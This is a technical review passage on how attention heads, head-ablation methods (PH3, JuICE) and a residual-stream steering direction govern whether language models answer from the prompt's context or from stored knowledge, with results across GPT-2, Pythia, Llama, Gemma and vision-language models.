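Researchers searched the 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4B using 100 prompts that the model answered from the context and 100 that it answered from memory. They used attribution to shortlist heads that consistently pushed toward one answer. They then multiplied each candidate's value vectors (the content it carries over) by different factors, and kept the head with the strongest effect toward the context answer and the one with the strongest effect toward the memory answer. The memory head was head 7 in layer 15.

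Multiplying the memory head's values by a negative number raised context answers on the full set from 26% to 86.2% and cut stored answers from 43% to 4%. A negative factor makes the head subtract what it would normally add, which is a stronger change than switching it off. Strengthening the head had a much smaller effect, raising stored answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that attention alone may not be enough to retrieve a fact, since other work locates facts in the MLPs.

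The intervention also changed how the model phrased its answers. The number beginning with "The capital of [country] is" rose from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of those 57,440 went on to give the context answer. A model that has started to repeat a sentence from the prompt can finish it by copying, so the head may have influenced the opening of the answer as well as the choice of city.

The head's weights suggest a narrow role. When Yu and colleagues decomposed them and translated the main directions into words, many of the words were geographical, such as "Italy", "Naples" and "Greece". Scaling the same head by the same factor failed on CounterFact, a dataset of facts from many domains, where the model gave fewer answers from either context or memory and more invalid ones. In a different sample of capital prompts, they found another head (head 11 in layer 11) with a similar effect but no readable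 theme in its weights. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the first head matters for capitals in one model, but not that it is a general switch between memory and context.

### Heads that lower the false answer

Ortu and colleagues applied attribution to a wider range of facts, using 10,000 "Redefine" prompts like the one about the iPhone. The context answer beat the stored answer in 96% of them in GPT-2 small. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two and has the stored answer winning in 96%, but the other results rule this out.)

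A few heads accounted for much of the difference. The labels below give layer and head, counting from zero, so L10H7 is head 7 in layer 10.

| Answer favoured | Heads in GPT-2 small | Share of the push toward that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Context | L7H2 and L7H10 | 75% of layer 7's |
| Context | L9H6 and L9H9 | 65% of layer 9's |
| Context | L10H0 and L10H10 | Not reported |
| Stored | L10H7 | 33% of the whole network's |
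| Stored | L11H10 | 37% of the whole network's |

When Ortu and colleagues ablated attention heads L10H7 and L11H10 together, the share of stored answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. GPT-2 rarely gave the stored answer to begin with, but the ablation removed most of the cases where it did.

L10H7 and L11H10 attend mainly to the false word, "Google", as the context heads do, rather than retrieving "Apple" from "iPhone". The context heads raise the score of "Google", whereas these two lower it, by 1.13 and 1.05 points on average, more than any other heads in the network. They add less to the score of "Apple" than the average head in their layers does.

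Some invented logits show how the stored answer can win in this way:

| | Google | Apple | Google minus Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except the suppressing head | 14 | 12 | +2 |
| The suppressing head | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Final logits | 11 | 12 | −1 |

Apple now has the higher logit, although the head added nothing to it. If these were the only two candidates, Apple's probability would rise from 12% to 73%. A head that raised Apple by 3 and left Google alone would have the same Δ_h of −3, so Δ_h alone can't show whether a head retrieves a fact or suppresses its competitor. These two mechanisms also have different side effects. If a third word, such as "Samsung", had a logit of 12.5, lowering Google would make the model answer Samsung.

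Ortu and colleagues then multiplied L10H7's and L11H10's attention to the false word by 5, and GPT-2 gave the stored answer 50% of the time, up from 4%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the rate from 30% to 50%. These heads can therefore influence the answer, but the experiment doesn't show whether they respond to the falsehood or only to the repetition.

### Do these heads suppress falsehoods or copying?

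McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, had already studied L10H7 on ordinary web text, where most of its behavior is unrelated to false premises. In their account, the head mainly acts when earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared. It attends back to that word and lowers its logit. For instance, after "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again, and L10H7 lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely.

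McDougall and colleagues' evidence comes partly from the weights of L10H7. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it lowers most. They also removed everything L10H7 does except these steps, and the head kept 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's predictions. None of these steps requires the word to be false.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the two explanations using a prompt with a true premise: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Strengthening the heads should make the model less likely to answer Apple if they suppress copying in general, but should make little difference if they suppress only answers that contradict the model's stored knowledge.

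GPT-2 became less likely to give the true answer when Campregher and colleagues multiplied the heads' attention to the stated word. It gave the true answer in less than 90% of cases at a factor of 5, and in less than 70% at a factor of 10. Pythia-6.9B also gave the true answer in less than 70% of cases at a factor of 10, and most of its other answers were "the" or "also".

Strong amplification can damage a model and might have caused some of these odd answers, but the decline had already begun at factors of 5 and below. In a separate control with false statements, strengthening random heads in the same GPT-2 layers by factors of up to 10 mostly left the context answers unchanged. These results and McDougall and colleagues' analysis of ordinary text make general copy suppression the better explanation for these heads' behavior.

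Similar heads also appear in tasks that require no factual knowledge. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with Mary. In the fully trained Pythia-160M, one head gives 93% of its attention to the second "John" and lowers the score of that name. Early in training, other heads already copied the repeated name, but this head gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention, and the model scored the right name higher in only 32% of prompts.

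Dahiya and Blondin then transplanted the head's final weights into the early model. This closed 35% of the gap between the early and trained models' average preference for the right name. Similar transplants closed 68% of the gap in Pythia-410M and 41% in Pythia-1B. A head can therefore improve a model's answers by countering excessive copying, without any information about which answer is true.

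If the heads only remove the false word, the true one must come from somewhere else, and in GPT-2 it often came from the prompt. Campregher and colleagues found that 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts contained the true answer in the subject's name, such as "Nintendo DS Lite" or "Microsoft Office 2007". When the heads' attention to the false word was multiplied by 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. In 45% of the others, it gave neither the true nor the false answer.

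Much of GPT-2's apparent recall could therefore be copying from a different part of the prompt. The evidence for recall is clearer in Pythia-6.9B. Only 28.6% of its prompts contained the true answer, and on the rest the intervention raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%.

### Results on other models, prompts and domains

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, also repeated Ortu and colleagues' experiments and found that the filter meant to keep only facts the model knew had not worked properly. GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, and Pythia-6.9B for 9,137. GPT-2 small may therefore have had no stored answer to override on many of its prompts.

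The main results held under a stricter filter. GPT-2 gave the context answer on 95% of the 6,098 prompts where it knew the fact and gave one of the two answers after the false statement. Dotsinski and colleagues again found a few specialised heads in GPT-2 and Pythia, and that the heads favouring the stored answer worked by suppressing the false word.

In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, attribution by contrast found one head that strongly favoured the context answer, while many heads pushed toward the stored answer. Switching off the context head, or multiplying the attention of the two heads that most favoured the stored answer by 5, had only mild effects, with stored answers rising from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues could not tell whether Llama has fewer specialised heads or attribution failed to find them.

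The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the heads did. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced "Redefine" with other words and, separately, replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"). The table shows how often GPT-2 gave the stored answer, as a share of the cases where it gave either the stored or the false answer. The last column shows this share after multiplying the attention of L10H7 and L11H10 to the false word by five. The paper calls this change ablation, although it strengthens the heads.

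| Prompt | Unmodified model | Attention × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Redefine", repeated sentence | 5.0% | 46.2% |
| "Review", repeated sentence | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| "Validate", repeated sentence | 6.3% | 50.2% |
| "Redefine", then a question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

Asking a question raised stored answers about as much as strengthening the heads did. The 94% should be read with caution because about a third of the question prompts produced neither answer after the intervention. Campregher and colleagues saw a similar effect when they changed only the first sentence, from "iPhone was developed by Google" to the pattern "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google". Stored answers rose from 412 to 2,186 out of 10,000. Both results suggest that GPT-2's strong preference for the context answer depends largely on having a sentence to repeat.

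The effect of the heads also depends on the subject matter. More than half of the GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers, where product names often begin with the company's name. After Dotsinski and colleagues strengthened the two heads, GPT-2 favored the stored answer more often than the context answer only in these two categories and in internet and telecoms. Gains were mostly smaller on a second dataset with different subjects, although only 228 of its prompts passed the filter.

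Campregher and colleagues traced some of this variation to individual heads. In GPT-2, the important heads varied in strength between categories, but each pushed toward the same type of answer throughout. In Pythia-6.9B, some heads changed direction between categories. For example, L24H5 pushed toward the context answer when the answer was a location and toward the stored answer when it was a language. Its average over all prompts was close to zero, so it would have seemed unimportant in an analysis of the whole dataset.

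Whether a head is labelled as favouring the context answer or the stored one can also depend on which word it attends to. L10H0 is one of the heads that favour the context answer in Ortu and colleagues' prompts. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) examined it on ordinary questions about capitals, where it mostly attends to the country and carries the country's name to the last position. The head seems to carry over whatever word it attends to, which in the iPhone prompts is the false one.

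Heads can even change roles when the strength of the conflict changes slightly, according to Li and colleagues (2025), who developed the JuICE method and whose work Fouilhé and colleagues cite. "Context head" and "memory head" are therefore best read as descriptions of what a head does on a given set of prompts.

### In-context and parametric heads in question answering

Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, looked for both kinds of head in a more realistic task, answering questions with and without a supporting passage. They studied instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Their method, relevance propagation, starts from the answer's score and works backward through the network, dividing the score among the components that contributed to it. Unlike direct logit attribution, it also credits a head whose output reaches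 the answer through later layers.

They compared two conditions. In the open-book condition, a passage contained a false answer and the model gave it. In the closed-book condition, there was no passage and the model answered correctly from memory. Each head's score is the difference between its average relevance in the two:

$$D_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{open}}[R_h(\text{context answer})] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{closed}}[R_h(\text{stored answer})]$$

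The 100 heads with the highest scores are the *in-context heads*, and the 100 with the lowest are the *parametric heads*. Ablating 100 heads of the relevant kind in Llama cut performance by 44% to 69%, depending on the test, while ablating random heads had little effect. Heads chosen on one set of questions also worked on another.

The parametric and in-context heads were not fully independent. Removing the parametric heads slightly improved Llama's ability to follow false passages, as we would expect if stored knowledge competed with the passage. But removing the in-context heads also hurt closed-book answers, which are given without a passage. Kahardipraja and colleagues explain this by dividing the in-context heads into task heads, which process the question, and retrieval heads, which copy the answer from the passage.

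Researchers tested these roles by moving head outputs between prompts. They took the task heads' output from a question about a person's life and inserted it into a prompt that contained a biography but no question. Llama answered the missing question with a score of 95 out of 100, compared with 18 for random heads. They also took the parametric heads' output from a prompt about one person and inserted it into a question about another. The score for answering with the first person's details was 39, compared with 7 for random heads.

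These parametric heads carry stored facts, whereas the memory heads in Ortu and colleagues' study, L10H7 and L11H10, lower the competing word's score. The method for finding parametric heads would probably miss a head like L10H7, because it counts only positive relevance and uses prompts that contain no false answer to suppress.

Also, neither condition requires the model to combine a premise with a stored fact, as the Eiffel Tower question does. In the open-book condition, the passage already contains the answer, and the closed-book condition has no premise. The study shows that both kinds of head exist in the same model, but not how they work together on one question.

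### What attribution can miss

Direct logit attribution measures only a head's direct effect on the output logits. Suppose a head carries "Paris" to the last position and a later MLP uses it to produce "Italy". The head is essential to the answer, but its Δ_h could be close to zero because it may add nothing directly to the score of "Italy". This is a minor problem when the model copies "Google" but a serious one when the model has to infer the answer, because inference depends on earlier steps that don't contain the answer.

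The method may also be biased toward late layers, where a head's output has less processing ahead of it. Gema and colleagues checked for this in two models by comparing their attribution scores with activation patching. Each method's ten most important heads were in the upper layers, but the two lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B.

Attribution can find an influential set of heads even when its ranking of the individual heads is unreliable. Gema and colleagues ablated the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B and tested whether the model could find an answer in a long text when the question shared no words with the relevant passage. Its score fell from 0.401 to 0, but stayed near 0.401 when they ablated random heads instead. Ablating the top 50 did not affect simple arithmetic or recall of stored facts.

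Attribution is also correlational, because it measures what a head writes during an ordinary run, not how the answer would change if the head wrote something else. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026), which uses attribution to study prompts with contradictory examples, adds ablations for this reason.

Ablating one head at a time can mislead because other heads may compensate. McDougall and colleagues found that when they removed L10H7, L11H10 often partly compensated, because the repeated word still had a high score and so triggered more suppression. Ortu and colleagues avoided this particular problem by ablating the two heads together.

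## Switching heads off or rescaling them

If context heads and memory heads promote different answers, removing one kind should let the other determine the answer. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) based a method called PH3 on this idea in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*. It worked well when a single sentence contradicted the model's stored knowledge. Later experiments with longer false passages showed that some heads change roles, and that removing ten heads can help less than removing three.

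### Finding and removing heads with PH3

Jin and colleagues used prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. Q: What is the capital of France? A:" and kept only the countries whose capital GPT-2 XL had stored. They first blocked attention from the last position to different parts of the prompt to trace where each answer comes from. When the model gave the stored answer, blocking attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, while blocking attention to the first "France" made it less likely. The model therefore gets "Paris" partly from the "France" in the false sentence. That "France" comes before "Rome", so the false claim can't affect what the model computes there.

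They then measured the effect of each head with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes one head while holding the others fixed. To find context heads, it takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on an altered prompt, in which a placeholder replaces the false capital, and save those outputs too.
3. Run the original prompt again with every head held at its output from step 1, except for one head, which receives its output from step 2.

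The head's score is the change in the model's preference for the context answer, averaged over many prompts:

$$S_h = \left[P(\text{context}) - P(\text{stored})\right]_{\text{original}} - \left[P(\text{context}) - P(\text{stored})\right]_{\text{patched}}$$

If a head carries "Rome" to the last position, replacing the word with a placeholder removes what it carries, so the head's score is positive. To find memory heads, Jin and colleagues instead replaced both mentions of the country and measured how much the preference for the stored answer changed. Path patching holds only the heads fixed, so the score includes effects that pass through later MLPs, which direct logit attribution misses, but excludes effects that pass through later heads.

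PH3 then sets the outputs of some heads to zero. It picks the heads that most reduce the model's preference for the desired answer, whether that is the stored answer or the context answer. Jin and colleagues used 200 prompts to choose what share of heads to remove, between 1% and 15%. Removing 5% usually worked well, which in GPT-2 XL means 60 of 1,200 heads.

Across eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, PH3 raised the average share of stored answers about capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%. By contrast, instructing the models to rely on their internal memory lowered the share of stored answers in all eight, from 60.6% to 0.4% in LLaMA2-13B. When used to favor the context instead, PH3 raised the average share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

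The heads that Jin and colleagues identified using facts about capitals also affected other kinds of fact, though less strongly. In GPT-2 XL, removing them raised the share of stored answers from 42% to 74% for official languages and from 42% to 53% for continents. In LLaMA2-13B, removing them cut context answers about continents from 93% to 45%, but stored answers rose only from 6% to 12%. The model gave neither answer in 43% of cases, so removing the heads often suppressed the context answer without restoring the stored one.

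PH3 also helped three models answer questions from retrieved passages. Removing 3% of heads raised the share of correct answers by an average of 4.8 percentage points. Jin and colleagues report 6.2 points, but that figure includes the effect of an added instruction. In GPT-2 XL, removing 3% of heads raised the share by 6.6 points, while removing 5% raised it by only 3.8.

### Heads that change roles

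Jin and colleagues suggested that context heads and memory heads may have mutually exclusive roles. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested this in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* with three versions of each question. Fouilhé and colleagues later reused these versions. The last column shows how often Gemma-2b produced the stored answer, averaged over six kinds of fact.

| Condition | Example | Stored answers |
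|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | "LeBron James plays the sport of" | 78.1% |
| False sentence | "LeBron James plays the sport of tennis. LeBron James plays the sport of" | 11.3% |
| False passage | A paragraph about LeBron James's fame as a tennis player, then a question about his sport | 0.2% |

Li and colleagues removed the attention output, the MLP output or both from one layer of Gemma-2b at a time, using the questions about capitals. Nearly every removal made the stored answer less likely on clean prompts and more likely with a false passage. With a false sentence, the results were mixed. Removing the attention output raised the probability of the stored answer in all three conditions for only 6 of the 26 layers, removing the MLP output did so for one layer, and removing both did so for none.

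The starting probabilities may explain part of this pattern. Gemma already favoured the stored answer on clean prompts, so damage to the model was more likely to lower that answer's probability than to raise it. With a false passage, the probability started near zero and could hardly fall.

The results for single heads are harder to explain this way. Li and colleagues took the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context answer after a false sentence, then removed the same heads after a false passage:

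| Head removed | False sentence: context answer | False sentence: stored answer | False passage: context answer | False passage: stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L8H0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| L15H6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| L9H3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| L13H5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

Removing L9H3 or L13H5 made the context answer more likely after a false sentence but less likely after a false passage. Removing L8H0 or L15H6 still made the context answer more likely after a false passage, so its probability could move in either direction. Li and colleagues describe the reversal in L9H3 and L13H5 as two of the top four context heads becoming memory heads. Their labels are the opposite of the usual ones, because a head whose removal makes the context answer more likely must have been working against that answer. Under the usual labels, L9H3 and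 L13H5 act as memory heads after a false sentence and as context heads after a false passage.

A head can change roles even though its weights stay the same, because its output also depends on what earlier layers have written to the residual stream. This determines both where the head attends and what information it reads there. A paragraph that repeatedly links LeBron James to tennis gives the early layers different input than a single sentence does, so a later head may also receive different input and promote the other answer.

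Heads also change roles in tasks without a false premise. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that head L11H4 lowers the correct answer's score in two rule-based tasks but supports the correct answer in an antonym task, where removing the head makes the score fall.

### Why removing more heads can help less

Li and colleagues next tested whether the benefits of removing single heads add up. On a small set of prompts with false passages, they ranked heads by how much removing each one alone raised the probability of the stored answer. They then removed the best heads together on the remaining prompts:

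| Heads removed | Probability of the stored answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.14 |

Removing any one of the ten heads helped, but removing all ten worked less well than removing three. This is probably because removing an early head changes the input to later ones. A later head that had supported the context answer may then start to support the stored answer, so removing it too makes the result worse. PH3 scores each head while holding all the others fixed, so its scores don't reflect these changes. It then removes many heads at once, which lets the remaining ones change.

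### How JuICE uses two runs

To avoid this problem, Li and colleagues developed JuICE (Just Run Twice), which can favour either answer:

1. **Choose the heads.** Take four facts, each in all three conditions. Scale the output of each head up and down, and record how the probability of the desired answer changes. Discard any head that lowers this probability in any condition, then keep the 5 best heads in smaller models or the 10 best in larger ones. JuICE makes separate selections of heads to strengthen and heads to weaken.
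2. **Run the model once.** Leave it unchanged and save the outputs of the chosen heads.
3. **Run it again.** Add a scaled copy of each saved output to what the head produces in this run:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{second run}} + \beta\, h_{\text{first run}}$$

The factor β is positive for heads that JuICE strengthens and negative for those it weakens. Li and colleagues chose the size of β using a separate set of prompts.

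An example with invented numbers shows why the saved outputs matter. Suppose an early head helps a later one find the word "tennis" in the prompt, and we want the stored answer, "basketball". The table shows how much the later head adds to the logit of each answer:

| | Tennis | Basketball |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | +4 | +1 |
| After removing the early head | 0 | +3 |
| After removing both heads in one run | 0 | 0 |
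| After removing the early head and subtracting the later head's saved output | −4 | +2 |

Removing both heads in one run discards the later head's new support for "basketball". JuICE with β = −1 keeps that support and subtracts the output the head produced in the unmodified model, which mostly favoured "tennis". This subtracted output stays the same even when the head behaves differently during the second run.

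### How well JuICE works

Li and colleagues compared JuICE with PH3, with a written instruction to ignore the prompt's claim, and with a version of JuICE that scales the same heads in a single run. They chose the heads using only facts about capitals, then tested all the methods on six kinds of fact. The table gives the average share of stored answers.

| Method | Gemma-2b, sentence | Gemma-2b, passage | Llama-2-7B, sentence | Llama-2-7B, passage | Llama-3-8B, sentence | Llama-3-8B, passage |
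|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 11.3% | 0.2% | 25.9% | 0.2% | 11.0% | 0.4% |
| Instruction | 29.6% | 10.5% | 55.0% | 19.8% | 70.1% | 3.7% |
| PH3, 4 examples | 25.7% | 0.1% | 79.0% | 48.9% | 77.1% | 41.9% |
| PH3, 200 examples | 41.1% | 42.4% | 82.0% | 54.5% | 78.1% | 39.2% |
| JuICE, single run | 59.4% | 52.7% | 74.4% | 71.1% | 77.4% | 73.7% |
| JuICE | 75.3% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 83.0% | 84.2% | 84.7% |

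With false passages, JuICE brought all three models close to or above their accuracy on clean prompts. On false sentences, PH3 did nearly as well as JuICE in Llama-2-7B and slightly better in a fourth model, OLMo-7B, so JuICE's clearest advantage is with passages. In Gemma-2b, the version of PH3 with 200 examples cut accuracy on clean prompts from 78.1% to 61.2%, whereas accuracy with JuICE was 79.1%.

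The second run accounts for only part of the improvement. With false passages, JuICE's single-run version beat PH3 by at least 10 points in each of these models, and the second run added 11 to 21 points. Unlike PH3, the single-run version selects heads that help in every condition and can strengthen heads as well as weaken them. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) also found that filtering the heads improved JuICE in every model tested, in conflicts between two facts stored in the weights.

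JuICE's selection examples cover the same three conditions as the test, so these results don't show how it would handle a different type of conflict. But it remained effective when Li and colleagues reworded the prompts, with Gemma-2b giving the stored answer 64.5% of the time after false sentences and 70.5% after false passages.

Li and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, using five datasets in which the correct answer follows the prompt. NQ-Swap consists of questions about passages with altered answers. The other four contain instructions that conflict with familiar text, such as asking for a quote that begins "Better late than" and ends in "early". Averaged over the five, JuICE raised accuracy from 45.0% to 66.2% in Gemma-2b and from 43.4% to 66.8% in Llama-3-8B. In the same models, PH3 with 200 examples reached 60.0% and 55.6%, and instructing the model reached 47.4% and 46.9%.

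JuICE did especially well on the proverb task, which Li and colleagues used to select the heads and also included in the averages. Without that task, JuICE's average lead over PH3 in Gemma-2b shrinks from 6.2 points to 3.5. Contrastive decoding, a simpler method that doesn't change any heads, beat JuICE on NQ-Swap in three of the six models. It compares the model's predictions with and without the passage and amplifies the difference.

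Neither team tested whether a model can combine a false premise with a stored fact, as the Eiffel Tower question requires. Jin and colleagues mention reasoning from both sources as future work. An intervention that weakens stored knowledge in general might make a model worse at answering such questions.

### A toy model of the conflict

Li and colleagues also analysed a toy transformer to explain how one head could contribute to both answers. It has two layers with one attention head each and no MLPs, and its word vectors are random and nearly orthogonal (almost unrelated to one another). The model must perform two tasks, and every sequence in both ends with the same trigger word. In the recall task, the sequence contains a subject, such as "China", and the model must output the fact paired with it, such as "Beijing". In the copying task, the trigger word also appears earlier in the sequence,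 and the model must output the word that followed it there, as an induction head would.

They proved that such a model can perform both tasks perfectly. As in induction, the first head marks each position with the word before it. The second head attends both to subjects and to any position marked with the trigger word, and promotes either the paired fact or the word to copy. A conflict arises when one sequence contains both a subject and an earlier trigger word. The model then gives the stored answer if

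$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

and otherwise copies from the context. C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the second head attends to the word to copy and to the subject. C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it then promotes the copied word and the stored fact. If C₁ = 3, C₂ = 2 and both C₃ and C₄ are 1, the left side is 20.1 and the right side is 7.4, so the model copies. Raising C₄ to 3 increases the right side to 22.2, and the stored fact wins.

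Removing the first head erases the marks, so the second head attends mainly to the subject and promotes the stored fact. Removing both heads makes the model's answer random. Li and colleagues proved that JuICE produces the stored answer in a case where copying originally dominated and removing both heads fails. But in this toy model, removing only the first head would also produce the stored answer if e^{C₂}C₄ is greater than C₃. The proof therefore explains why removing both heads is harmful, but it doesn't show that a second run is necessary.

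Li and colleagues' account of how training could create the second head needs stronger assumptions. The first head must already work perfectly, the attention must be linear (no softmax), the word vectors must be exactly orthogonal, and each fact must appear only once in training. Li and colleagues connect C₄ with the finding by Yu and colleagues that models answer from stored knowledge more often when asked about frequently mentioned countries. The training proof doesn't cover this connection, because it assumes that every fact is equally frequent. The toy model also lacks the MLPs that help real transformers recall facts.

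### Conflicts between images and stored knowledge

Models that accept images can be used to test whether small sets of heads also control other kinds of conflict. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2026) showed two of these models unusual pictures, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and asked them to complete sentences like "The wolf is howling at the". The models favoured "moon" without the picture, but when shown the pictures, LLaVA-NeXT-7B favoured the stored answer in only 27% of 436 examples.

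Using attribution, Ortu and colleagues selected 20 heads that favoured the answer from the image (image heads) and 20 that favoured the stored answer (memory heads), out of 1,024 heads in LLaVA-NeXT and 768 in Gemma3-12B. To favour stored answers, they multiplied the image heads' attention to the image by 1 − λ and the memory heads' attention to the text by 1 + λ, both at the last position. The share of examples in which the stored answer outscored the image answer rose to 74% in LLaVA-NeXT and up to 83% in Gemma3. The reverse intervention lowered it to 16% in LLaVA-NeXT. Changing 100 random heads had little effect.

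These percentages compare only two words, so they overstate how often the model would give the stored answer. At λ = 3, the strongest setting in the main experiments, the stored word's average rank among all possible next words in LLaVA-NeXT fell from 3rd to 31st, because the intervention made many other words more likely than the stored one. This setting also multiplies attention to the picture by −2, so the image heads subtract visual information instead of ignoring it.

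The evidence that the heads are not specific to one set of pictures is better. Ortu and colleagues repeated the search on images of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. Of the 20 image heads they found, 13 in LLaVA-NeXT and 14 in Gemma3 were the same as before, as were 10 of the 20 memory heads. Two random selections of this size would share fewer than one head on average. The memory heads overlapped less than the image heads, but *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) warns that even a low overlap can't establish that two datasets involve separate mechanisms.

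The image heads also don't seem necessary for ordinary vision. When their attention to the image was blocked at the last position, accuracy on yes-or-no questions about which objects an image contains stayed at 84% in Gemma3 and 87% in LLaVA-NeXT. Without the image, both models scored 50%, which is chance. But other heads may have compensated, so this doesn't prove that the image heads act only during a conflict.

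Small sets of late heads can therefore influence the answer in models that process images too, but an earlier step may already have weakened one of the two answers. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave models a false statement in text, then asked about something they either named or showed in a picture. When asked for a building's country, Gemma-3-12B gave the stored answer 2% of the time if the prompt named the building and 83% if it showed a picture. This gap varied widely, and Gemma-3-27B showed almost none on the same question.

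To explain the difference, Paraselli and colleagues blocked attention from the building's name to the false statement, starting in the earliest layers. This made the stored answer much more likely. Most of the increase disappeared when they also restored the MLP outputs at the name to their values from the unmodified run, so the attention had worked mainly by stopping the MLPs from recalling the stored fact. The same block had little effect with pictures, probably because the model needs more layers to recognise the building and the MLPs have already recalled the fact by then. Intervening only on late heads would miss this earlier suppression.

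## A direction that sets whether the model follows the prompt

Removing or rescaling heads can push a model toward one answer, but it doesn't show where the model chooses between the context and its stored knowledge. Minder and colleagues looked for that step, reasoning that in a knowledge conflict a model has to extract the stored answer, extract the context answer, and choose between them, not necessarily in that order. They found a single direction in the residual stream of one layer that controls the choice.

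### One question under opposite instructions

To isolate the decision, Minder and colleagues designed a task called *controllable context sensitivity*. Each example puts the same context and question into two prompts that differ only in an instruction. If the context falsely gives London as France's capital and the question asks for that capital, the two prompts have these correct answers:

| Instruction | Correct answer |
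|---|---|
| Rely only on the context | London |
| Disregard the context | Paris |

They scored models by *pair accuracy*, the share of examples on which the model answers both prompts correctly. A model that always repeats the context answers half of the individual prompts correctly but has a pair accuracy of 0.

The main dataset covers 23 kinds of fact, each contradicted by a paragraph that a language model wrote. Comparing the two runs is informative only if the model follows both instructions, so Minder and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples, changing only its attention weights. The fine-tuned model reached a pair accuracy of 95%.

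### Where the choice happens

They then used activation patching between the two prompts, replacing only attention outputs at the last position. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, which allows over four billion combinations of layers to patch, so they searched in three steps:

1. Patch layers from the bottom up until the other prompt's answer becomes likely at some point in the network.
2. Drop the lowest layers from the patch for as long as that answer stays likely.
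3. If a later layer suppresses the answer again, add that layer to the patch.

Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. When the patch switched the model from the stored answer to the context answer, "London", the context answer remained unlikely until after layer 24. The patched layers had therefore passed on which source to use, but not yet the answer itself.

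To find where the answers themselves arrive, Minder and colleagues patched between prompts with the same instruction but different answers. For example, both prompts told the model to ignore the context, but one asked for the capital of France and the other for Italy's. To replace the context answer, they only had to patch layers after layer 23. The stored answer arrived mainly between layers 13 and 18, but layer 24 then suppressed it unless they patched that layer too. Because both replacements required patching layer 24, they suggest that this layer reads the recorded choice and loads one answer or the other.

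The evidence that the model chooses a source before it retrieves the answer is stronger for the context answer than for the stored one. The layers that retrieve the stored answer overlap with those that set the choice, so the model may already be retrieving "Paris" while it is choosing which source to follow.

The MLPs at the last position seem to matter less than attention. Patching their outputs in every layer gave the other prompt's stored answer an average probability of at most 54%, compared with 86% after patching the attention outputs of only seven layers. This fits the account by Geva and colleagues, in which MLPs retrieve facts at earlier positions and attention moves them to the last one.

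### Learning the direction and setting its value

The search for the direction took place at layer 16, the last of the layers that switch the choice. Minder and colleagues wanted a vector u of length 1 such that the part of the residual stream lying along u carries the choice and the rest carries everything else. Any residual-stream vector h splits into these two parts:

$$h = (I - uu^\top)h + uu^\top h$$

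To learn u, the researchers ran the model on pairs of prompts with opposite instructions. In one run, they replaced the part of the activation along u with the corresponding part from the other run, then ran the remaining layers. Training adjusted u to make the other prompt's answer more likely, while the model's weights stayed fixed.

Once they had u, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the value along u directly:

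$$h' = (I - uu^\top)h + cu$$

For Llama, c = 6 makes the model follow the context and c = −6 makes it answer from stored knowledge. These values were chosen on a separate set of examples.

A small example with three dimensions shows what the update does. Let u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), h = (1, 2, 3) and c = 6:

- The current value along u is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2.
- The part of h along u is 2.2u = (1.32, 1.76, 0).
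- Subtracting it leaves (−0.32, 0.24, 3).
- Adding 6u = (3.6, 4.8, 0) gives h′ = (3.28, 5.04, 3).

The value along u is now 6, whatever it was before. Adding 6u to h would have raised it to 8.2. The third number doesn't change because u has no component in that dimension.

### How well the direction works

On the fine-tuned model, steering without any instruction gave a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% for written instructions. The same direction worked on the original instruct model, which had no training on the task. Steering reached 73% there, well above its accuracy with written instructions. Minder and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning did not create the mechanism.

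The steered base model, which has had no instruction tuning, scored 0% when the prompt contained no worked examples. With ten examples in the prompt, it scored higher than the steered fine-tuned model. The direction therefore exists in the base model too, and the model probably scored 0% without examples because it didn't answer in the expected form.

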